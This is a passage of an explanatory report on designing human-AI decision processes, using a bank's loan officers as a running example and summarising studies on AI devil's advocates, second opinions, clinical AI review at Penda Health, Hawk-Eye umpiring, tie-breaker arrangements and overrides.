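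Groups with the successful objector talked the longest but rated their own performance lowest, at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups where the objector to the advisor spoke only at the start. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8, compared with 4.4 in groups without an objector. Their lower self-ratings might reflect healthy doubt on a hard task, but their lower ratings of teammates are more worrying for a committee that has to keep working together. A bank that judged the objector by a satisfaction survey might drop the only version that worked.

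The objectors sometimes repeated an argument or kept asking about facts that weren't in the profile, and members of some groups began to joke about them or ignore them.

### Experiments with later models

GPT-3.5 was already old by 2025, and a newer model would probably repeat itself less and raise better points. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), Córdova, Chiang and colleagues tested a related system that used GPT-5. They had 138 groups of three choose the best of three job candidates, and the system supported 92 of the groups. Each member knew some facts that the others didn't, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them. The system could summarise the discussion, prompt quiet members or play devil's advocate. After every message, it scored each of these options from 0 to 100 and used the highest-scoring one if its score exceeded 70. Quick agreement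 without objections raised the score for playing devil's advocate.

All three members chose the right candidate in 33% of groups without the software and 57% of groups with it. This is a large improvement, particularly as the software didn't have the facts about the candidates. But nobody can tell how much of it came from the objections, because most groups also received summaries. A group also counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with the software were much more likely to vote unanimously, whether for the right candidate or a wrong one. The groups had no AI advice to accept or reject, so this experiment doesn't show whether the objections in Chiang and colleagues' experiment would work better with a newer model.

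*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studies groups where disagreeing is risky. Each of 24 groups had three "seniors" and one "junior", whose bonus supposedly depended on the seniors. A system using GPT-4o questioned the majority's view every eight messages, and a separate check stopped it from repeating itself. The objections improved the atmosphere and participants' satisfaction, but across the whole experiment about 80% of final decisions still matched the seniors' preference. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment couldn't test accuracy.

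In another version, the junior could privately message the AI, which reworded the message and posted it as its own. Juniors contributed more this way but felt less safe and less satisfied. A bank could reasonably let software raise its own objections, but it should be wary of having the software present an employee's objections as its own.

Even well-timed objections may lose their effect over time. A participant quoted in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) said they tended to ignore an AI devil's advocate more "the further it went on".

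### Second opinions from a person or another AI

A second opinion can also challenge an AI's advice, though it sometimes agrees with the AI. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which people decided whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI advisor was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. Many participants also saw an answer from another person who had judged the same reviews without AI.

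The researchers chose three sets of these peers based on how often the peers agreed with the advisor. The table compares these sets with a devil's advocate.

| Source of the second opinion | Disagreed when the AI was right | Disagreed when the AI was wrong | Second figure ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers who mostly agreed with the AI | 18% | 40% | 2.3 |
| Peers who agreed about half the time | 49% | 53% | 1.1 |
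| Peers who mostly disagreed | 69% | 73% | 1.1 |
| Devil's advocate | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Disagreement from the first set of peers was evidence that the AI was wrong, but disagreement from the other two sets was almost uninformative, so those peers were close to being devil's advocates without intending it. Even when a peer from the first set disagreed, the odds were still 1.3 to 1 that the AI was right, because it had been right so much more often to begin with.

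In the first experiment, 428 people saw a second opinion on either every review or none. All three sets of peers made people accept both wrong and right advice less often. The peers who disagreed most had the strongest effect on both, as we would expect if people treat any disagreement as a reason for doubt. With the peers who mostly agreed, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. At those rates, second opinions improve accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 66% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, they would cause about 43 extra errors per 1,000 decisions.

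In the second experiment, some of the 516 participants were told that the second opinion came from another AI, which made no significant difference. The opinions were still the human peers' answers, so the experiment tested how people react to the label. A real second AI might share the first one's weaknesses and agree with the mistakes that the bank wanted it to catch.

In the third experiment, with 336 people, some groups had a button they could click to see a second opinion. Under-reliance still rose in these groups, while the fall in over-reliance was no longer significant. Nearly two-thirds of the people with the button never clicked it. Lu and colleagues then compared those who did with similar people who had no button. Among the 31 who clicked and were shown the peers who mostly agreed with the AI, over-reliance was 47%, compared with 61% in the matched group, and under-reliance did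 not rise significantly. Under-reliance did rise among those shown the peers who mostly disagreed.

This result is promising for second opinions on request, but tentative. It comes from a small exploratory comparison, and people who ask for another opinion may differ from those who don't in ways that matching on education or age can't remove. The 31 people who asked were also not very good at choosing when to do so, asking on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right.

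### Counter-arguments when trust is high

Another way to limit objections is to show them only to people who seem too trusting. *Adjust for Trust*, which also tested the ten-second pauses described earlier, tried this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Participants answered 30 questions, seeing the AI's recommendation after giving their own answer. After each question, they learned whether they and the AI had been right, then rated their trust in the AI. When the rating was above 8 out of 10, the next recommendation came with one or two reasons why it might be wrong.

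The extra reasons reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10–23% and improved accuracy. They helped less when they appeared every time. When the AI was overconfident, highly trusting people who always saw the extra reasons did worse than those who never saw them.

High trust is a sign that the person may not be checking the AI's answers, though it doesn't mean the AI is wrong. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Trust ratings may have worked better here than in the fact-checking experiment because participants updated them after every question, when they had just seen whether the AI was right.

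Loan officers don't get that feedback, and they would soon tire of rating their trust forty times a day. The researchers tried to infer trust from the AI's recent record and similar clues, but none of their methods was good at detecting when trust was high or low. A bank could instead look for signs of inattention, such as a run of approvals in which the officer never opened the accounts. This seems sensible but would need its own test.

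### Setting up a devil's advocate

For the bank, most of the work lies in deciding where an objection is worth the interruption.

1. Choose the target from past disagreements. When the officer and the model disagree, the model is right more than twice as often, so an objection to it would usually support the wrong side. When they agree, they are both right on 720 files and both wrong on 20. If objections led officers to correct half of those 20 errors, the gain would disappear once they also abandoned 10 of the 720 right answers, or 1.4%. The bank should therefore object only to agreed answers where a mistake would be very expensive, such as the hotel loan, or where it knows the model is weak. If the model is often wrong and officers follow it anyway, its advice is the better target.

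2. Give the objector something to work with. It needs the whole file and a description of the cases missing from the model's training, so that it can say "the model has seen few seasonal businesses" instead of asking whether the officers are sure.

3. Decide when it speaks. Officers should record their own views first, so that the bank can see what the objection changed. The objector can then speak if they agree quickly without discussing any reason to refuse. It should be able to answer replies, since the interactive version did best in Chiang and colleagues' experiment, but it should stop when it has no new point to make.

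4. Find out whether officers are ignoring it. A low rate of changed answers doesn't show this, because most objections to a good model deserve rejection. The bank can instead switch the objector off for a random share of the files that qualify for it and compare the final decisions, counting right and wrong advice separately. If officers accept just as much wrong advice with the objector as without it, it isn't helping. Replies that no longer address its points, or documents it mentions that nobody opens, are earlier signs. If officers reject more right advice as well, they are paying attention, but the objector is making them doubt everything, and the bank should use it on fewer files or turn it off.

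## Using AI to check finished human decisions

Unlike a devil's advocate, an ordinary reviewer raises an alert only when it detects a likely error, such as a loan approved for a borrower the model predicts will default. The absence of an alert is therefore evidence that the decision is correct, and loan officers will tend to treat it as confirmation.

### Alerts, silence and thresholds

The formula for objections also applies to alerts. The bank's model is right on 90% of files. If its errors are independent of the officer's, it disputes 90% of her wrong answers and 10% of her right ones. An alert therefore multiplies the odds that she is wrong by nine, and silence divides them by nine. How often the alerts are false depends on how many errors she makes to begin with. For 1,000 files:

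| Officer's errors | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false | Errors without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 31% | 20 |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 68% | 5 |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 84% | 2 |

The model is equally accurate in every row, but the best officer gets the highest proportion of false alerts, more than five for each correct one. She will probably learn to dismiss every alert.

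The bank could raise the threshold so that the model flags an answer only when it is very confident that the answer is wrong. Suppose it then catches 60% of errors and flags 2% of right answers. The best officer would get 12 correct alerts and about 20 false ones, which is much more manageable. But the model would miss 80 of the 200 errors made by the other officer, up from 20. Her unflagged files would be wrong 9% of the time, up from about 3%, so the absence of an alert would be less reassuring.

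An alert is worth showing if

chance the answer is wrong × benefit of the alert > chance it is right × cost of a false alert.

If catching a bad loan saves a bank 20 times what an unnecessary second look costs, and officers take every alert equally seriously, the bank should show an alert whenever the chance of an error is above about 5%. In practice, each false alert makes officers less likely to read the next one, so the best threshold is higher.

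False alerts were a problem for early AI code reviewers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to criticise code written by other models. These critics caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate instructions can make a model criticise correct code more often. Telling an AI reviewer to look harder may therefore only make it report problems on weaker evidence.

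### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested an AI reviewer in everyday medical work. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, spend a year as interns and then treat patients on their own. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the reviewer, AI Consult. Each time a clinician finishes part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the record to GPT-4o and displays one of three signals:

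- A green tick means that the model has no concerns.
- A yellow bell means moderate concerns, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- A red pop-up means a safety-critical concern. The clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing but doesn't have to follow it.

An early version had no green tick, so clinicians couldn't tell whether the software had found nothing or hadn't finished, and they waited in case an alert was still coming.

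Penda also had to move the check earlier. At first, the check ran when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was uncomfortable taking it back. The bank should likewise check an officer's decision after she enters it but before she tells the baker.

For the study, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran unseen and recorded the alerts it would have shown. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of those visits. The error rates below come from the main seven weeks and are calculated from the published reductions.

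| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

Errors were common, which is when a reviewer's alerts are most often correct. The physicians worked from written records, so better note-taking may explain part of the improvement. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

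Physicians found errors in 20.5% of diagnoses and 33.6% of treatments for which the tool's final signal was green. For tests, the error rate did not detectably differ by colour (29% after red, 33% after yellow and 31% after green). Some of these errors may be differences of opinion, because pairs of physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, but a clinician who took green as approval would still often be mistaken. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the Penda clinician Vyonne Njeri says she values the tool as a "second thumbs-up or thumbs-down". She also credits it with prompting her to listen to a baby's heart, which led to the diagnosis of a heart defect.

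### Getting clinicians to act on alerts

At first, clinicians mostly left the serious alerts unresolved. At Penda, the share of visits in which at least one final signal was red began at 35–40% both for clinicians who could see the alerts and for those who couldn't, so the alerts were changing very little. In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were too small to distinguish from chance.

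Penda then cut the software's average response time to under three seconds. Colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached clinicians who weren't using it, and managers told clinicians how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Only the clinicians with the tool got this coaching, so the study measured the combined effect of the tool and the coaching.

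Penda's target also has a weakness, because it treats every red alert as correct. Physicians found no meaningful error in 54% of the diagnoses left in red, a group that includes cases where the clinician never saw the alert. A clinician judged by the target therefore has a reason to change a correct diagnosis. Penda could avoid this by having physicians check a sample of alerts and counting only the correct ones.

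*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of patient outcomes that began four days after the first study ended. The trial followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, who had no added incentives to follow the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Failures included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, missed diagnoses and death. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

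The trial didn't show that patients benefited, though it could have missed a modest benefit. It was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate, and one of its researchers told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Physicians did rate clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when the clinicians had the tool.

Agweyu and colleagues report that the physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% in full, 57.3% in part and 23.2% not at all. The physicians considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases, so under-reliance was probably the larger problem.

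*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier version, which clinicians had to ask for advice. It found signs of both too little and too much reliance. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of 1,469 visits. But the AI made harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes, though clinicians might have written some of them anyway. Penda's own audit of 100 outputs from that version had found none unsafe. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, a random sample of 100 would almost always include at least one, so the two reviews probably used different standards. A hospital that audits its own AI reviewer should have outsiders judge some of the same cases.

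### How review changes the first judgment

People may decide differently when they know a check will follow. The share of Penda visits that began with a red signal fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and stayed at 45–50% among those without it. The clinicians with the tool had learned either to avoid common mistakes or to write notes that the software would not flag.

Tennis offers a cleaner test because cameras record where the ball landed, whatever the umpire calls. In 2006, tournaments began to let players challenge calls. Umpires still made the first call unaided, but Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 mm, made the final ruling on challenges. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 men's matches without Hawk-Eye review to 589 with it. The table shows umpires' errors per 100 calls on balls that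 landed within 100 mm of the line.

| Error | First calls without review | First calls with review | Left after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball was out, umpire called "in" | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Ball was in, umpire called "out" | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Total | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

After Hawk-Eye review was introduced, umpires' overall error rate on first calls fell by 1.1 percentage points, or about 8%, after adjusting for differences between matches, though this could be chance. Umpires showed no general sign of becoming careless because Hawk-Eye would catch their mistakes. However, their error rate on the hardest serves, those landing within 20 mm of the line, rose by 7.3 percentage points from about 32%.

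The kind of error changed more clearly. Wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 points for balls that landed up to 20 mm out, while wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line. The fall in wrong "out" calls could be due to chance on its own, but the overall shift towards calling "in" was statistically significant. The shift was smaller and no longer significant when the researchers compared only tournaments they had observed both with and without review.

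Umpires had a reason to prefer wrong "in" calls to wrong "out" calls. If Hawk-Eye overturned an "in" call, the point was normally over. A wrong "out" call had already stopped the rally, so the umpire had to decide whether to replay the point or award it, and the players could dispute that decision too. Within matches, umpires also shifted their calls away from the type of mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed, and they shifted more after a wrong "out" call. Major League Baseball introduced challenges to ball and strike calls in 2026, and Almog and colleagues cite *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026) as evidence that baseball umpires also adjust briefly after reversals.

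The bank could see a similar shift towards refusing loans. An officer who approves a loan against the model's warning will look foolish if the borrower defaults, but nobody will find out if she wrongly refuses the baker. She can avoid embarrassment by declining borderline applicants, which would also reduce the bank's recorded losses. A trial on old files would not reveal this shift, because nobody was reviewing the officers when they made those decisions.

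The effect on effort may depend on who sees the work. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) found that online workers produced more when they knew an AI would evaluate them instead of a person, but the quality was lower for a given amount of work. The umpires' mistakes appeared on a stadium screen, while an officer may be the only one who sees the bank's alert. The umpires' steady overall accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that officers would stay careful.

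### When clients see the correction

Public correction may encourage care, but it can damage a professional's standing with clients. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people play students planning their courses with a human advisor. In some versions, the advisor missed an invalid course choice. The advisor then found the mistake by checking a rule book or asking an AI to check, or an AI flagged it automatically. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

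Participants trusted the advisor less after a mistake, even though the mistake had been corrected. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to use the advisor again was 4.4 when the advisor found the mistake by checking the rule book, compared with 6.4 when there was no mistake. It was 4.9 versus 6.1 when the advisor asked the AI, and 5.3 versus 5.9 when the AI stepped in automatically. The drop was smallest with automatic correction, but the differences between the three drops could be due to chance. Participants did not trust the AI more for having caught the mistake. The AI was always right in this experiment, so they never saw it make errors that they could weigh against its corrections.

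Some loss of trust is reasonable, because the advisor made a mistake. But clients may never hear about the mistakes of an advisor whom nobody checks, and could trust that advisor more despite the lower reliability. This gives professionals a reason to resist a reviewer whose corrections clients can see. A private alert before the client hears the decision avoids most of the problem. Patients in the Penda trial never saw the software, and they were equally satisfied whether or not their clinician had it. If a wrong decision has already reached the client, the bank should still admit and correct it.

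### Signs that people are leaving the checking to the reviewer

A reviewer can do harm even if its alerts are useful. Suppose again that the officer accepts 34% of correct objections and rejects 80% of wrong ones. If her initial accuracy is 80%, she ends with 845 correct answers in 1,000. If she starts skimming files because she expects a warning, and her initial accuracy drops to 70%, she ends with about 778, fewer than the 800 she would have got right with her old habits and no reviewer. The reviewer makes her decisions worse once her initial accuracy falls below about 73%.

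The clearest sign is therefore a fall in the accuracy of first answers, so the bank must save each one before an alert can change it. A rise in the number of alerts, in this example from 260 to 340 per 1,000 files, would appear earlier and be easier to measure. Harder files would also produce more alerts, so the bank should do as Penda did and run the model for a comparison group of officers without showing them the alerts.

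In the example, errors without an alert would rise from 20 to 30. The bank can find them by having someone recheck a random sample of unflagged files. It should look especially for mistakes the model can't detect, such as a question the officer never asked the baker. Shorter reading times and unopened bank statements are also worth investigating, although an officer may have become quicker at the job.

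A more direct test is to switch the alerts off on randomly chosen days and tell officers in advance. If their first answers are more accurate on those days, they have been relying on the AI reviewer for some of their checking. The model can keep running on those days, with its alerts sent to a colleague who handles them before any decision goes out.

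## Choosing who makes the final decision

So far the loan officer has made the final decision, whether the model advised her or checked her answer afterwards. The bank could instead let the model decide and allow officers to reverse its decisions, or divide the files between the model and the officers. It could also have the officer and the model judge each file separately and combine their answers by a fixed rule, such as bringing in a second officer when they disagree.

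The table compares these rules on 1,000 files, with officers right on 80%, the model right on 90% and independent errors.

| Rule | Who decides | Right answers | Files officers read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The officer, after seeing the model's output | 845 | 1,000 |
| Override | The model, unless an officer reverses it | 900, plus correct overrides, minus wrong ones | As many as they choose to check |
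| Division | The model on the 800 files where it is most confident, an officer on the other 200 | 920 | 200 |
| Tie-breaker | An officer and the model separately, then a second officer if they disagree | 928 | 1,000, and 260 of them twice |

The third row uses the same split as the example of a model that abstains. The model is right on 95% of its 800 files and 70% of the other 200, while officers are right on 80% of those 200. The last two rows are best cases because they assume that the files the model gets wrong are no harder than usual for people.

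### Settling disagreements with a second person

In the tie-breaker arrangement, the first officer reads the file and answers without seeing the model's output. If her answer matches the model's, it stands. If not, a second officer reads the file, also without seeing the output, and the second officer's answer is final.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) calculates the accuracy of this arrangement by adding the probabilities of the three ways it can reach a right answer. Let pH be the accuracy of each officer and pAI the accuracy of the model.

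- The first officer and the model are both right: pH × pAI = 72%.
- The first officer is right, the model is wrong and the second officer is right: pH × (1 − pAI) × pH = 6.4%.
- The first officer is wrong, the model is right and the second officer is right: (1 − pH) × pAI × pH = 14.4%.

The total is

accuracy = pH·pAI + pH²(1 − pAI) + (1 − pH)·pAI·pH,

which comes to 92.8%. The second officer reads 26% of the files, so the bank pays for 1.26 readings per file. A majority vote of officers, with a third voting only when the first two disagree, would take 2.32 readings per file and be right on 89.6%.

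The arrangement beats the model alone only if the officers are accurate enough. The model is right in 180 of the 260 disagreements, or 69%. The second officer is right in 80% of them, so she makes fewer mistakes than the bank would by always siding with the model. If officers were right on only 75% of files, the model would also be right in 75% of the disagreements, and the arrangement would be as accurate as the model. Below 75%, the bank would make fewer mistakes by letting the model decide alone.

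The second officer has an easier task than an officer who gets advice. An advised officer who disagrees with the model has to work out whether its output is right, while the second officer only has to judge the loan. In the example, each officer is right on 64 of the 80 files where only the model was wrong. On the 180 files where only the first answer was wrong, the second officer gets 144 right. The advised officer gets 61, because she is reluctant to give up an answer she has already reached.

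### Tie-breakers and advice compared in ten datasets

The same team compared the arrangement with ordinary advice in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), using ten datasets from earlier experiments. The datasets contained over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. Doctors diagnosed skin cancer and bowel lesions, and laypeople judged deepfake videos, news headlines, online reviews and whether offenders would be arrested again. Every dataset included judgments made with and without the AI's advice, in some cases by the same people at different times.

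For each case, the researchers took the AI's answer and the answers of every possible pair of people who had judged without AI, and worked out what the tie-breaker arrangement would have decided. They then compared its accuracy with that of people who had received advice. The tie-breaker arrangement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

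Advice with explanations usually still did worse than the tie-breaker arrangement. In four of the datasets, some participants had seen explanations, in 16 versions overall. The tie-breaker arrangement did better than 11 of these, about the same as two and worse than three. The three that beat it all came from an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, where the AI was 87% accurate and people working alone were right only 51% of the time, so as tie-breakers they were hardly better than a coin flip.

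Most of the difference between the two arrangements comes from how they settle disagreements:

| Case | Advised person ended with the right answer | Tie-breaker gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

The loan officer's 34% and 80% come from the left-hand column. Out of every 100 cases, the advised people got about 17.5 of these disagreements right and the tie-breakers about 21. The tie-breakers did better because, when the AI was right, they sided with it twice as often as the advised people did, and disagreements where the AI was right were the more common kind.

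People were much worse at stopping the AI's errors under the tie-breaker arrangement. Across all cases where the AI was wrong, this arrangement was 11.9 points less accurate than advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people working without AI. When the AI was right, it was 10.4 points more accurate than advice. The tie-breaker arrangement was more accurate than advice overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. An organisation that only wanted to keep wrong AI output from taking effect would do better with advice.

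At those rates, the tie-breaker arrangement is more accurate than advice as long as the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. If accepting a wrong output does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the AI has to be right about 85% of the time.

The averages also suggest that the tie-breakers added little to the AI. Someone who always sided with the AI would have resolved about 21 disagreements correctly per 100 cases, the same number as the tie-breakers. Results varied between datasets, and in some the arrangement did beat the AI. But a bank that could let its model decide alone should compare the tie-breaker arrangement with that option as well as with AI advice.

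### Why advised people do worse

Berger and colleagues explain the weakness of advice with signal detection theory, a method for describing how people tell a real signal from noise. It separates the ability to tell right advice from wrong advice from a general tendency to accept or reject advice. The first is

d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed),

where z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Someone who follows right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero. The loan officer's rates are 34% and 20%, so her d′ is −0.41 − (−0.84) = 0.43. She can tell them apart, but not well. To match the second officer in the bank's example by following 80% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, she would need a d′ of about 1.68.

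The general tendency, called response bias, is minus half the sum of the same two z-values. Hers is 0.63, and a positive number means she leans towards rejecting advice. This leads to more mistakes when the AI is more accurate than the person. In the hotel-review experiment, people could have matched or beaten the tie-breaker arrangement by accepting more of the AI's advice, without getting any better at spotting its mistakes. Where people and the AI were both very accurate, as with book reviews, accepting more or less advice wouldn't have been enough, and people would have had to get much better at telling good advice from bad.

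### When people and the AI make the same mistakes

The tie-breakers in the ten datasets were right on only 47% of the disagreements where the AI was wrong, probably because cases that mislead the AI often mislead people too. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, the tie-breakers would be as accurate on these cases as on any others.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* gives a version of the formula for errors that coincide. It measures the overlap between two judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict from their accuracy and 1 when they always agree. If kappa is 0.3 both between the two officers and between the first officer and the model, the first officer and the model are both wrong on 59 files instead of 20, and nobody looks at those files again. The second officer is right on 86% of the files the first officer got right, but only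 56% of those she got wrong.

| | Independent errors | Kappa of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| Model alone | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Tie-breaker | 92.8% | 87.3% |

The tie-breaker arrangement is still more accurate than advice but is now less accurate than the model. With these accuracies, it loses its advantage over the model once kappa reaches about 0.14. Assuming independence can therefore overstate the arrangement's accuracy, so the bank should first measure the overlap on its own files.

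The companion paper's results fit this pattern. In six datasets on skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest and political forecasting, the tie-breaker arrangement was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. The AI alone was more accurate than the arrangement in all six. The arrangement is most useful where the law, the public or the organisation requires every final answer to come from a person.

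### What a second person costs

The ten-dataset comparison somewhat favors the tie-breaker arrangement over advice, because the tie-breaker arrangement uses more people. The share of cases the second person had to judge ranged from 22% (book reviews) to 49% (hotel reviews). A bank could also bring in a colleague on disputed files when an officer receives AI advice, but the researchers didn't test that combination.

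The result depends heavily on how well the second person performs. In the five studies where the same people had judged with and without advice, Berger and colleagues sorted participants into low, middle and high performers. When a high performer broke the tie, the arrangement beat advice by 17 points if the first judge was a low performer, 9.7 if a middle performer and 5.6 if a high performer. When a low performer broke the tie, it did worse than advice by 1 to 3.3 points. The bank should therefore have junior officers read the files first and reserve its best officers for the disputed quarter.

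All this evidence comes from a reanalysis of existing experiments. The "second person" was another participant who had judged the case alone, so nobody was actually asked to break a tie. A real second officer would know that someone disagreed with the model, which might make her more careful or lead her to guess which answer was the model's. The first officer might take less care if she knew that a colleague would read any file where she and the model differed. In four of the ten datasets, different people had judged with and without advice, so the researchers had to estimate how often advice changed someone's mind. The analysis also reduced every decision to two options. With three or more options, the second person can disagree with both earlier answers, and the organisation needs another rule for those cases.

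Whether or not it improves accuracy, the arrangement lets the bank choose which kind of mistake it makes more often. The bank can do this without retraining any officers, by changing how readily the model answers "decline". If the model declined every file, a loan would need both officers' approval, and if it approved every file, one officer's approval would be enough. A bank that worries more about bad loans than lost customers can have the model decline at a lower estimated risk of default, so that more loans need both officers' approval.

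### Letting the AI decide the cases it is sure of

Dividing the cases between AI and people saves more human work than any rule that has a person read every case. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) worked out where to divide them and then tested the result. Their participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each right answer. The AI, GPT-4o, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these estimates to make them well calibrated.

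In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, which made following it no better than guessing, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability above 69% or below 33%, people were right less often than if they had followed it.

That gives a simple rule. The AI should decide a case if

its stated confidence > the accuracy of people who see its output at that level of confidence.

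About 2,000 new participants then tried five arrangements, eight statements each. The table omits the arrangement that showed the AI's probability in three broad bands, which did about as well as the one that showed the exact figure. Human time is averaged over all statements, and those the AI decided count as zero.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
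| People with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest alone | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI was 2.6 points more accurate than giving people advice on all of them, and it took less than half the time. It was also 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone, so the people's judgments improved accuracy. Showing people the AI's probability on the remaining statements made no significant difference, which makes sense because the AI had little useful information about those statements.

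Participants put in less effort when the AI looked confident. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when it gave even odds. This is partly sensible, since there is less to find out. The reduced effort did little damage to accuracy in this experiment, except perhaps on statements that the AI confidently rated false. But a bank that has an officer review files on which the model is confident, mainly to catch its mistakes, should expect her to look least closely at those files.

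Agarwal and colleagues instead trace most of the lost accuracy to participants' overconfidence in their own findings. Participants gave the AI's probability roughly the weight it deserved. The researchers estimate that correcting the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the underuse of the AI's information would have raised it by 0.1. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, professional radiologists judged their own ability well but gave the AI too little weight. Telling loan officers how accurate the model is might therefore help at one bank but not at another, where officers need to learn how often they are wrong themselves.

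The researchers also calculated what a statistical formula could achieve by combining each participant's stated probability with the AI's. It reached 75.3%, hardly better than dividing the statements. But participants had already seen the AI's probability when they gave their own, so this result doesn't show how well a formula would do with independent judgments.

A bank that copies this design needs a model whose reported confidence matches its accuracy. If the model is right on only 75% of the files where it reports 95% confidence, the bank will be giving the model files that officers would judge better. Participants also learned the right answer after every statement, which loan officers don't. As with abstention, handing the uncertain files to officers helps only if they judge them better than the model would.

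The bank could also combine the two designs, letting the model decide the 800 confident files and using the tie-breaker arrangement on the rest. Assuming the example's accuracies and independent errors, it would get about 933 files right with 276 readings, compared with 928 right with 1,260 readings if it used the tie-breaker arrangement on every file. If officers were right on only 70% of the uncertain files, it would still get about 917 right. These figures are only calculations, but they suggest that a second opinion helps most on the files where the model is unsure. Breast-screening trials with real patients have tested other ways of dividing cases.

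### When people override the AI

An organisation may let the AI decide and rely on people to override its mistakes. On a yes-or-no question, overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. Only 64 of the loan officer's 183 overrides are right, so they lower accuracy.

On the statements where the AI was confident, Agarwal and colleagues' participants were less accurate than the AI, so their departures from its answer must also have been wrong more often than right. The more confident a well-calibrated AI is, the more a person needs to know to overrule it correctly. If the AI is 95% confident and the person knows nothing about the case that the AI doesn't, only one override in 20 will be right.

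Judges in American bail hearings have more experience and far more at stake. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a 2023 working paper by the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, examined their overrides. It found that 90% of the judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm than the algorithm would have done, and most chose their overrides no better than at random. The other 10% did better, and seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm didn't have and to overreact less to striking events.

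This suggests that the bank should ask what an officer knows that isn't in the model's data. Before she reverses a decision, it could require her to name such a fact, such as a supply contract the baker signed last week. It could also check how each officer's past overrides turned out, at least for the loans the bank made, and give the power to override to officers with good records.

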